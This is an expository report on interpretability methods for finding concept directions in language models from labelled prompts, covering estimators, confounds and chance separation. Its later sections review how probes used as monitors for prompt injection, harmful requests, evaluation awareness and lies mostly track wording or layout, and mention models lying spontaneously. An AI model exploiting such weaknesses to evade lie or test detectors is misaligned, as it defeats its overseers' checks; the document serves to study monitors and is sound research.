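# Finding interpretable features in language models with and without labelled prompts

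## Activations, directions and how labelled prompts yield a concept direction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its developers design the training procedure, but they have to find out afterwards what the network learned, and the numbers inside a trained model come with no description. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of the work consists of finding something inside the model that corresponds to a meaningful property of the text, such as being about geology or containing a false statement.

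Many researchers start with a property they want to find. They write or collect prompts that have it and prompts that lack it, run both groups through the model, and compute what separates the two sets of internal states. Other researchers run ordinary unlabelled text through the model, use an algorithm to split the internal states into parts, and then work out what each part represents. Labelled prompts allow simple methods and quick checks, but they can only reveal properties that somebody thought of in advance. It is still unclear how far methods without labels overcome this limitation, and finding out requires knowing exactly what the labels contribute.

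### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model with 36 layers, the list has 1,280 entries, so each activation is a point in a space of 1,280 dimensions. Researchers most often read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, leaving out a normalisation step, as

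$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention module moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

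A single entry of the list often doesn't stand for one property. Early interpretability work examined entries, or neurons, one at a time and found many that respond strongly to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. There is also no reason to expect the individual axes of the residual stream to be special, because no operation there acts on the coordinates one by one. The model could compute the same thing with the axes rotated.

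Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors $v$ in activation space. An activation $a$ gets a score $v \cdot a$, the dot product, which measures how far $a$ extends along $v$. A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ lies along one axis.

The claim that properties correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form it holds for everything a model represents, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

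$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

with one direction $\phi_i$ per feature and a strength $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input $x$. The weak form says only that some properties work this way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the strong form as false for some models and the weak form as well supported, and Barez and colleagues reach much the same verdict: a useful approximation in some settings.

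The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, but for very many more that are nearly perpendicular. The price is interference. Taking the dot product of the sum above with one feature's direction gives

$$\phi_j \cdot h = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j),$$

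which is the wanted strength plus a leak from every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular. If only a few features are active at a time, the leak stays small. Polysemantic neurons are what one would expect under superposition, though they do not prove it: Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons arise even when the network has a dimension to spare for each feature. The leak matters for everything below, because some of the labelled methods differ mainly in what they do about it.

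This report distinguishes four terms. A *concept* is a property of text that a person can name. A *feature* is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. A *direction* is any vector, meaningful or not. A *latent* is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions without labels. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers adopted "latent" because "feature" had come to mean several things.

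Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, whereas Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, tie the word "concept" to human understanding. The narrower sense suits methods that use labelled prompts, since people cannot sort prompts by a property they don't recognise.

An experiment can seem to work even when the feature it finds differs from the concept the researchers were looking for. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction for truth in the LLaMA-2 models, using statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They raise the possibility that some models instead represent "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. The two properties nearly coincide in simple statements about cities, so a direction for either would separate the true statements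 from the false ones well.

### Starting from the component or from the concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field into two approaches. In reverse engineering, the investigator identifies "the roles of network components" by decomposing the network into components, proposing a role for each, and testing the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, the investigator looks for "network components for given roles", starting with a role such as "represents whether the statement is true" and searching for a component that fills it.

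Researchers who start from components may find parts that have no simple description. Those who start from a concept instead will nearly always find a direction for it, because in a space with thousands of dimensions some direction will separate almost any two small groups of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise using concept-based probes only to generate hypotheses about the network, which further experiments should then confirm.

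All the labelled designs belong on the concept side, and they share a skeleton. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, set it out in three steps:

1. Build two sets of prompts, one in which the concept is active and one in which it is not.
2. Choose a token position and collect the activation there, at each layer, for every prompt.
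3. Compute a vector that distinguishes the two sets of activations.

In their own data, the label records only whether a prompt contains an added prefix. They take 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. They add a prefix to half of the prompts, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

### Difference in means

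The plainest way to carry out the third step is to average each group and subtract. With $\mu^+$ the mean activation of the group that has the concept and $\mu^-$ the mean of the group that lacks it,

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit direction $\hat v$. Turning the score into a yes-or-no classifier also requires a threshold, and the natural choice is the score of the midpoint between the means. The labels only determine which average each activation goes into.

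Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and there were two prompts in each group:

- with the concept: $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$
- without it: $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$

The means are $(4,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the difference is $(3,0)$ and the unit direction is $(1,0)$. A prompt's score is therefore its first coordinate. The midpoint of the means is $(2.5, 1)$, which puts the threshold at 2.5. The positive prompts score 3 and 5 and the negative prompts both score 1, so the classifier gets all four right. The negative prompts differ from each other by 2 along the second coordinate, but that variation averages out.

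The weighted-sum picture shows when this should work in a real model. If $h = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, then

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = \sum_i \left(\bar\alpha_i^+ - \bar\alpha_i^-\right)\phi_i,$$

where $\bar\alpha_i^+$ and $\bar\alpha_i^-$ are the average strengths of feature $i$ in the two groups. Features that vary a great deal but have the same average in both groups drop out. If the concept's feature is the only one whose average differs, the result points exactly along $\phi_c$, the direction of that feature, however much $\phi_c$ overlaps with other directions. Any other feature whose average differs contributes its own term; such a feature is a confound.

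### Logistic probes and concept activation vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which models the probability of the label as

$$P(y = 1 \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and picks the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise the total prediction error

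$$-\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(w \cdot a_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot a_i + b)\big) \Big],$$

often with a penalty on large weights. The concept direction is $w$ divided by its length. In this method each label is a target that the probe must hit for its own prompt, and prompts near the boundary between the groups influence the result far more than prompts well inside their own group.

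Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and made it a general tool for looking inside networks. Sharkey and colleagues, though, trace the first probes of language representations to two papers from 2015. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes separated the classes steadily better at deeper layers. They attributed this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

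A label that the investigator brings along need not behave that way. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, took the 60 items of a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of the "Big Five" trait domains, and trained a five-way version of the probe at every layer,

$$p_\ell(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell(x) + b_\ell).$$

Accuracy shot up within roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed on a plateau to the end.

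Concept activation vectors are linear probes with a second stage. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, worked mainly with image classifiers. The user supplies examples of a concept, say striped textures, and a set of other images for contrast. A linear classifier separates the two sets of activations, and the concept activation vector $v_C$ is the normal to its boundary, $w/\lVert w \rVert$. The second stage asks whether the network's output for some class $k$ is sensitive to that direction. With $f_k$ the output as a function of the activation, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

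$$S_{C,k}(a) = \nabla f_k(a) \cdot v_C,$$

and the test score is the share of class-$k$ inputs for which it is positive. The labels go into finding $v_C$, and the derivative then needs none. An attraction of the method was that nobody had to choose the concepts before training: a user could define one afterwards with a handful of examples. Kim and colleagues listed finding concepts automatically as future work.

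### When the noise is uneven

On the four example points, logistic regression gives the same direction as the difference in means, $(1,0)$. This is the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, and logistic regression converges to that direction whenever a line can separate the groups and there is no penalty on the weights. The threshold moves from 2.5 to 2 because the far point $(5,1)$ affects its group's mean but not the widest gap.

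For the directions to differ, the variation inside the groups has to lean. Keep the same two means, but let a second, unrelated feature push activations back and forth along the diagonal $(1,1)$:

- with the concept: $(3,0)$ and $(5,2)$
- without it: $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$

The difference in means is still $(3,0)$. On the first coordinate the positives score 3 and 5 and the negatives 0 and 2, so a gap of only 1 separates the groups. A logistic probe separates them better by tilting to $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, where the diagonal variation disappears and the gap grows to about 2.1. This direction is 45 degrees away from the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark describe the same effect with hypothetical data. When an unrelated feature has a direction that is not perpendicular to the concept's, logistic regression turns away from the concept's direction to cancel the interference.

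A correction connects the two answers. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's own mean. Marks and Tegmark use $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ for classifying new data drawn from the same source, which amounts to Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. They prove that logistic regression finds this same direction given unlimited data and equal covariance in both groups. In the example $\Sigma$ has no inverse, since all the noise lies on one line. Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to each coordinate makes it

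$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $\Sigma^{-1}(3,0)$ then points along $(1.1, -1)$, close to the tilted probe. The penalty on the weights works the other way. With groups of equal size, a heavy enough penalty brings the logistic direction back to the difference in means, so the two methods are better thought of as ends of a scale.

The better direction depends on the use. The tilted one has more margin for sorting prompts like those in the training set. The untilted one looks safer for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change its output. Adding $(3,0)$ moves the negative point $(0,0)$ to $(3,0)$ and $(2,2)$ to $(5,2)$, both of which are real positive points. Adding $(1.5,-1.5)$, a step along the tilted direction, changes the probe's score by the same amount. But it moves $(0,0)$ to $(1.5,-1.5)$, where no prompt from either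 group lies, although the probe scores that point as a clear positive.

Marks and Tegmark compared difference-in-means and logistic directions in real language models. They computed truth directions from statements about cities, then added or subtracted them while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference in means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The logistic direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, though the two classified the statements about equally well. Most of this gap disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the difference in means scored 0.58 and 0.89 and the logistic direction scored 0.55 and 0.99. The advantage of the difference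 in means is therefore real, but it can't be relied on in every model.

The activations alone also cannot determine which direction belongs to the concept. The four uneven points are consistent with the concept lying along $(1,0)$ and the diagonal feature being noise. They are equally consistent with the concept lying along $(1,-1)$, if the diagonal feature happens to be stronger, on average, in the positive prompts, because $(3,0) = 1.5\,(1,-1) + 1.5\,(1,1)$. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing something about the prompts.

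### Principal components of paired differences

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) popularised a third estimator as part of a procedure called linear artificial tomography, named by analogy with brain scanning. For a concept, the procedure places each stimulus in a template that asks the model to consider how much of that concept is in the text and ends with "The amount of <concept> is". For a behaviour such as honesty, it uses matched prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and a reference prompt that does not.

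They then take differences between activations and extract the first principal component, the direction along which the differences are largest overall. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, abbreviates the step to $v = \mathrm{PCA}(A^{(i)} - A^{(j)})$. Written out, with $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$ for each pair,

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2.$$

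Pairing the original four points in the order given yields the differences $(2,1)$ and $(4,-1)$. Their first component is about $(0.99, -0.11)$, which is six degrees off the difference in means. Pairing the points the other way round gives a component six degrees off in the opposite direction. With hundreds of pairs, these deviations largely cancel.

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean of the data first, which can do more damage. If every difference runs from negative to positive, the mean of the differences is the difference in means, so subtracting it removes the direction we want. In the example, this leaves $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the first component points along the diagonal between them. Leaving the mean in avoids this, and so does choosing at random which member of each pair to subtract from the other.

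The squared score is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so the method finds an axis but does not determine its sign. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the sign by checking whether the scores correlate positively or negatively with the labels. Their version therefore uses labels both to form the pairs and to choose the sign.

Zou and colleagues use no labels by default. They report that unlabelled text, or text the model wrote itself, gives a usable direction when placed in the template. Differences between arbitrary pairs then reflect whatever varies most in the activations, so the template has to be designed so that the concept varies most. For behaviours, though, the investigator writes the experimental and reference prompts, and so knows which group each prompt belongs to.

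Computing the difference in means requires labels that record which group each prompt came from. Davarmanesh and colleagues nevertheless call both this method and principal components "unsupervised", presumably because neither involves training a predictor.

### Ranking single units

The methods so far combine all coordinates. An alternative keeps the neuron as the unit of search and uses the labels to grade each one. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treat every unit as a ready-made classifier. They run sentences that contain a concept and sentences that do not through the model, record each unit's highest response anywhere in each sentence, and rank the sentences by that response. A good unit puts the positive sentences at the top. The measure is average precision,

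$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N^+} \sum_{k\,:\,b_k = 1} \frac{\text{positives among the top } k}{k},$$

where $b_k$ is the label of the sentence at rank $k$ and $N^+$ is the number of positive sentences. A perfect ranking scores 1. There is no fitting, and the labels serve only to mark the list.

On the original example points, the first coordinate ranks both positives above both negatives, so its average precision is 1. The second coordinate ranks a negative first, then the two positives in a tie, then the other negative. Its average precision is 0.67 if the tied points are counted together, slightly below the 0.68 that random orderings of four such points give on average. With small groups, average precision should be reported alongside a baseline.

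Suau and colleagues studied 1,641 concepts, each a word in a particular sense. For each concept, they used 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and 100 to 1,000 that did not. They counted a concept as present in a model only if at least one unit passed a fixed, very high threshold. In RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, a median of seven of the 221,184 units per concept passed a threshold of 0.95.

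The results depended a good deal on which negative sentences were used. For most concepts, the negative sentences lacked the word, and nearly all of these concepts had a unit scoring above 0.90. A unit can score well in this case just by responding to the word itself. For 297 concepts, the negative sentences used the same word in a different sense, such as "note" in music rather than "note" as a reminder, and many of these concepts went undetected.

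Harada and Hamada applied the same ranking to their personality items, using each MLP unit's value before the nonlinearity at the final token. For each trait domain, the positives were that domain's items and the negatives were the items from all other domains. They took the 1,000 top-ranked units per domain in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found them concentrated around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

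Their cut-off is relative, whereas Suau and colleagues used an absolute one, so "selective" is a weaker claim here. Any labelling of 60 sentences, even a random one, would yield a top 1,000 units. The small overlap they found between domains is some evidence that the sets are distinct, but units that rank one domain's items first will tend to rank the other domains' items lower, so the method itself produces part of that separation.

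Searching unit by unit can also miss concepts because of superposition. A direction spread evenly over 1,280 axes has a component of less than 3% of its length along each. No single unit would then score well, even if the model represented the concept clearly.

### How much the choice of formula matters

Davarmanesh and colleagues compared these estimators (except the ranking of units) on a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and fields of expertise. They added each concept's direction to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers to five questions showed the concept. The table gives the average success rate for two ways of choosing the token at which to read activations. The first uses a fixed position near the end of the prompt, as in earlier work. The second uses the candidate token with the highest attention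 weight on the inserted prefix, chosen separately for each layer.

| Estimator | Fixed token | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Principal component of differences | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

The choice of estimator makes little difference at the fixed token. Changing the token has a much larger effect, with the difference in means scoring between 24% and 49% at other fixed positions. The absolute scores are inflated because each question counts the best result over several steering strengths, but this applies to every row. When a paper reports failing to find a direction for a concept, the cause may only be the choice of token.

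The labels can also be improved. A prefix about a fear of snakes should change the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet a yes-or-no label treats the two prompts as equally good examples. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 on each prefixed prompt with the amount of attention that the chosen token gives to the prefix. With these labels, linear regression's score rose from 50.8% to 83.5%. The usual formula for the difference in means cannot use graded labels.

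### When a language model writes the groups

Writing two groups of prompts for every concept is slow, and Sharkey and colleagues suggest automating it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues did so for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The user names a trait, such as sycophancy, and briefly describes it. A language model then writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to avoid it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the mean activation over the answers that show the trait minus the mean over those that don't.

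In this pipeline, a language model labels the prompts, which would otherwise be sorted by hand, using a person's description of what to look for. The estimator is still the difference in means, so computing it still requires knowing which answers came from which instructions.

Much the same holds for the stimuli that Zou and colleagues had the model generate for itself. They argue that text no person has annotated is free of annotation bias, which they consider important for reaching representations beyond human ability. With this method, nobody has to judge whether each text has the concept, but a person still has to enter the concept's name in the template.

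## Do the prompt groups differ only in the named concept?

A difference in means recovers the concept's own direction only when there are no confounds, that is, when the average feature strengths satisfy

$$\bar\alpha_i^+ = \bar\alpha_i^- \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ other than the concept } c.$$

The prompt groups must match, on average, in everything the model represents except the concept. This includes properties that the investigator never noticed, such as punctuation, length or the letters in the words. Individual prompts can differ by any amount, as long as the group averages match.

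### What a template does to the direction

Suppose the concept adds a vector $u$ to the activation and a certain template, say a fixed opening phrase, adds another vector $v$. The investigator happened to use the template in 90% of the positive prompts and 10% of the negative ones. Then

$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = u + (0.9 - 0.1)\,v = u + 0.8v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, this lies $\arctan 0.8 \approx 39$ degrees from $u$. If $v$ is twice as long as $u$, the angle is $\arctan 1.6 \approx 58$ degrees, and the "concept direction" is closer to the template than to the concept.

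With the longer $v$, the resulting classifier ignores the concept entirely. Scoring each kind of prompt with $u + 0.8v$ and putting the threshold midway between the group means, at 2.1, gives:

| Prompt contains | Share of its group | Score | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and template | 90% of positives | 4.2 | positive |
| Concept only | 10% of positives | 1.0 | negative (wrong) |
| Template only | 10% of negatives | 3.2 | positive (wrong) |
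| Neither | 90% of negatives | 0 | negative |

The classifier labels a prompt "positive" exactly when it contains the template. It is still 90% accurate, and it will be just as accurate on held-out prompts (ones set aside before training) if they come from the same source, because they have the same 90/10 mix. Testing on held-out prompts can reveal that a probe has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works equally well in both sets. On new prompts with the template in half of each group, accuracy would drop to 50%, which is chance.

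A logistic probe could do better here because it can use the prompts that break the pattern, which show that only $u$ separates the groups perfectly. Averaging mostly hides the effect of those prompts. If the template appeared in every positive prompt and no negative one, neither method could distinguish $u$ from $v$.

Something similar happened with probes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined the usual way of training and testing such probes. The positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same conversations. The two groups therefore also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

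Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline from seven numbers describing position and length, without access to the model. Its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then tested the probes on "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks with no injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins across six models. The probes still ranked the real attack above its twin most of the time (a median AUROC of 0.87), so they had learned something about injections, but also a lot that was unrelated.

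### Probes that followed wording and layout

Harmful requests are another popular target. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told harmful requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites correctly, but 83% to 100% after GPT-4o paraphrased them. Much of what the probes had learned was how people in these datasets phrase harmful requests. The probes also responded to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

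Later evidence is slightly more favorable to the probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to make keyword matching fail. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

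Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Layout is an obvious confound, because test prompts usually come from benchmarks with rigid formats such as multiple choice, while ordinary prompts come from chats. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) partly controlled for this. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length and 0.598 for one counting special characters. Length or special characters alone are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's result, but it could still be detecting other features of a multiple-choice layout.

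Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the layout and purpose of prompts separately, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. There were four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, chat messages, chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts standing in for informal tests. Devbunova trained one probe on only benchmark questions and chat messages, matched in length, and a second on all four kinds. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

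| Prompt | Correct answer | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat message | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat message in benchmark layout | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detects the template's layout rather than style, since rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second probe's success is harder to interpret because all the informal tests were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset. A probe could score 100% on them by detecting that dataset.

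Probes for lying have a less visible confound. The honesty method of Zou and colleagues pairs two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be untruthful, and follows both with the same true statement. The statement is consistent with the first instruction and violates the second, so "honest" coincides with "did as instructed" in every training pair.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and seven other earlier designs for detecting truth, lies or deception. In one test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the probe built by Zou and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.07, meaning that it nearly always ranked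 the obedient falsehood as more truthful. A probe trained on the statements about cities and Spanish words from Marks and Tegmark also scored 0.07. All the others scored below chance too, with one exception, and that one had an AUROC of 0.20 when models gave false answers in character, for instance as a flat-earther.

The training data may also contain the wrong kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Those figures pool lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one.

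These results show that the probes could succeed on their training prompts without using a representation of harm, testing or lying, but the models may still have such representations.

### What accuracy leaves open

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from confounds alone, using an image classifier, ResNet50, rather than a language model. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with it and 50 without. They then trained a second probe whose positive examples were images without horses that the first probe had classified as horses. Although none of its positive examples contained a horse, the second probe found real horses nearly as well as the first. Averaged over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were 81% accurate and the second probes 74%.

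The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is built in, because the first probe was used to choose the second one's training images. In a separate test without that problem, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects and put them on random backgrounds. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for logistic probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for differences in means, with chance at 50%. The pasted images are odd in other ways, and even probes trained to attend to the object only reached about 60%, so perhaps not all of the fall comes from losing the original backgrounds.

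More training data helped the logistic probes but not the differences in means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that averaging limits the influence of counterexamples, so one example of a horse on a beach hardly changes the mean of a hundred horse examples. This complicates the case for the difference in means as the safer direction for steering. Although it does not tilt to cancel noise, it includes in full any confounding difference between the groups.

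An older check on probes deals with a different worry. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads a property from the activations or simply learns the task by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

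- A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

Linear and nonlinear probes look equally good on the real task alone, but comparing those results with the control task gives one reason to prefer linear probes. Researchers have disputed the control's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed tag makes the control fairly trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows that control accuracy drops substantially on a model with random weights, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

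Control tasks measure how easily a probe can memorise, not whether the prompt groups match, so a probe can have high selectivity because of a confound. The template classifier above is 90% accurate on the real labels, and would score about 50% on new prompts if the labels were assigned at random. Its selectivity would be high, at 40 points, even though it detects the template. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline check in 2026, and take a high value to mean that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when the prompts are confounded.

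### Twenty words in five frames

In 2026 an independent researcher ran a small study of how much prompt wording explains an apparent difference between abstract and concrete concepts. The study examined the roughly 16,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million parameters. It used ten abstract words, such as "censorship", and ten concrete ones, such as "limestone". In an earlier round, the two groups of words had activated almost entirely separate sets of latents. But the abstract prompts had all mentioned a nuance in a debate, and the concrete ones had all mentioned the components of something, so the template always matched the label.

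The follow-up kept the same words but changed the text around them. It measured overlap as the number of latents active in both groups divided by the number active in either, so 0 means the groups share no active latents and 1 means they have exactly the same ones.

| Text around the word | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original templates, different for each group | 0.059 |
| Four frames shared by both groups | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
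| None (the bare word) | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The mismatched templates clearly exaggerated the separation, since the shared frames give about three to four times as much overlap. They did not create all of it, because bare words also separate. The study doesn't report the overlap between two arbitrary groups of ten words, so it is difficult to say how much separation remains. In the earlier round, two contrasts that the researcher considered weak, positive against negative and animate against inanimate, had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.29. The Wikipedia figure is higher than either, but it isn't strictly comparable because real sentences activate many unrelated latents and the researcher read the activations at the word itself instead of the last token.

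The researcher also looked for "robust" latents, those at least twice as active on one side as on the other in four or more of the five frames, and found 57 on the concrete side and 18 on the abstract side. Based on descriptions of what these latents respond to, the researcher judged that roughly 30% of them qualified only because of the particular words in the list. One responded to the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain.

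Varying the frames could not have removed that latent, because the m is in every frame. All 75 robust latents were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, but those sentences contained the same twenty words, and the study did not check whether the latents still favoured the same side there. The five frames produce 100 prompts, but for any latent that responds to the word itself there are only twenty independent examples.

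### Separation by chance

With so few examples and so many units, some units will separate the groups by luck. Take a unit whose values are continuous and have nothing to do with the concept, and rank $n$ positive and $n$ negative prompts by its response. Every ordering is equally likely. There are $\binom{2n}{n}$ ways to choose which $n$ prompts come out on top, and two of them separate the groups perfectly: all the positives on top, or all the negatives. Among $N$ such units, the expected number that separate the groups perfectly is

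$$\frac{2N}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

Suppose the model doesn't represent the concept at all. For $N = 16{,}384$, a common size for a sparse autoencoder, an investigator with five prompts per group should still expect $32{,}768 / 252 \approx 130$ units to separate the groups perfectly. With ten prompts per group, the expected number falls to $32{,}768 / 184{,}756 \approx 0.18$, so the investigator should usually find none.

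Sparse units change these figures because they are exactly zero on most prompts, which produces ties. With five prompts in each group, a unit active on fewer than five of the ten can't separate the groups perfectly, because it is zero on at least one prompt in each group. The 130 therefore falls to 130 times the share of units active on at least five prompts.

Researchers who study sparse units often use a looser standard, though, such as requiring a unit to be active mostly in one group of prompts. If a unit is active on three randomly chosen prompts out of twenty, all three will fall in the same group of ten about 21% of the time.

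Unintended differences between the groups are a bigger problem for linear probes than for single units, because a probe can combine every coordinate and so separate almost any two small groups. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes perfectly separated the training images for all 148 of their concepts.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, with brain scans divided into some 100,000 small volumes called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select units and to measure how well they do. In their demonstration, they used all the data to choose voxels that differed between experimental conditions, then split the data into a training half and a test half. On the test half, they appeared to be able to identify both what people were looking at and which task they were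 doing, with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same analysis gave equivalent results.

When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for what people saw fell only to about 75%, so part of the original finding was true. They also found at least one analysis that used test data for selection in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008.

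*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, includes a simulation closer in scale to a sparse autoencoder, with 20,000 features of pure noise and 80 samples in each of two classes. Test accuracy was 91% when features were selected on all the samples, but 45% to 56% when they were selected on the training samples alone.

The equivalent mistake in a language model is to pick the latents, layer or token position that best separates the prompt groups, and then report the separation on those same prompts. A few new prompts are enough to rule out most units that separated the groups by chance. Of the 130 such units, about one in 252 would also separate five new positives from five new negatives in the same direction, leaving an average of 0.5 units. But units that track a confound will still separate the groups if the new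 prompts share that confound.

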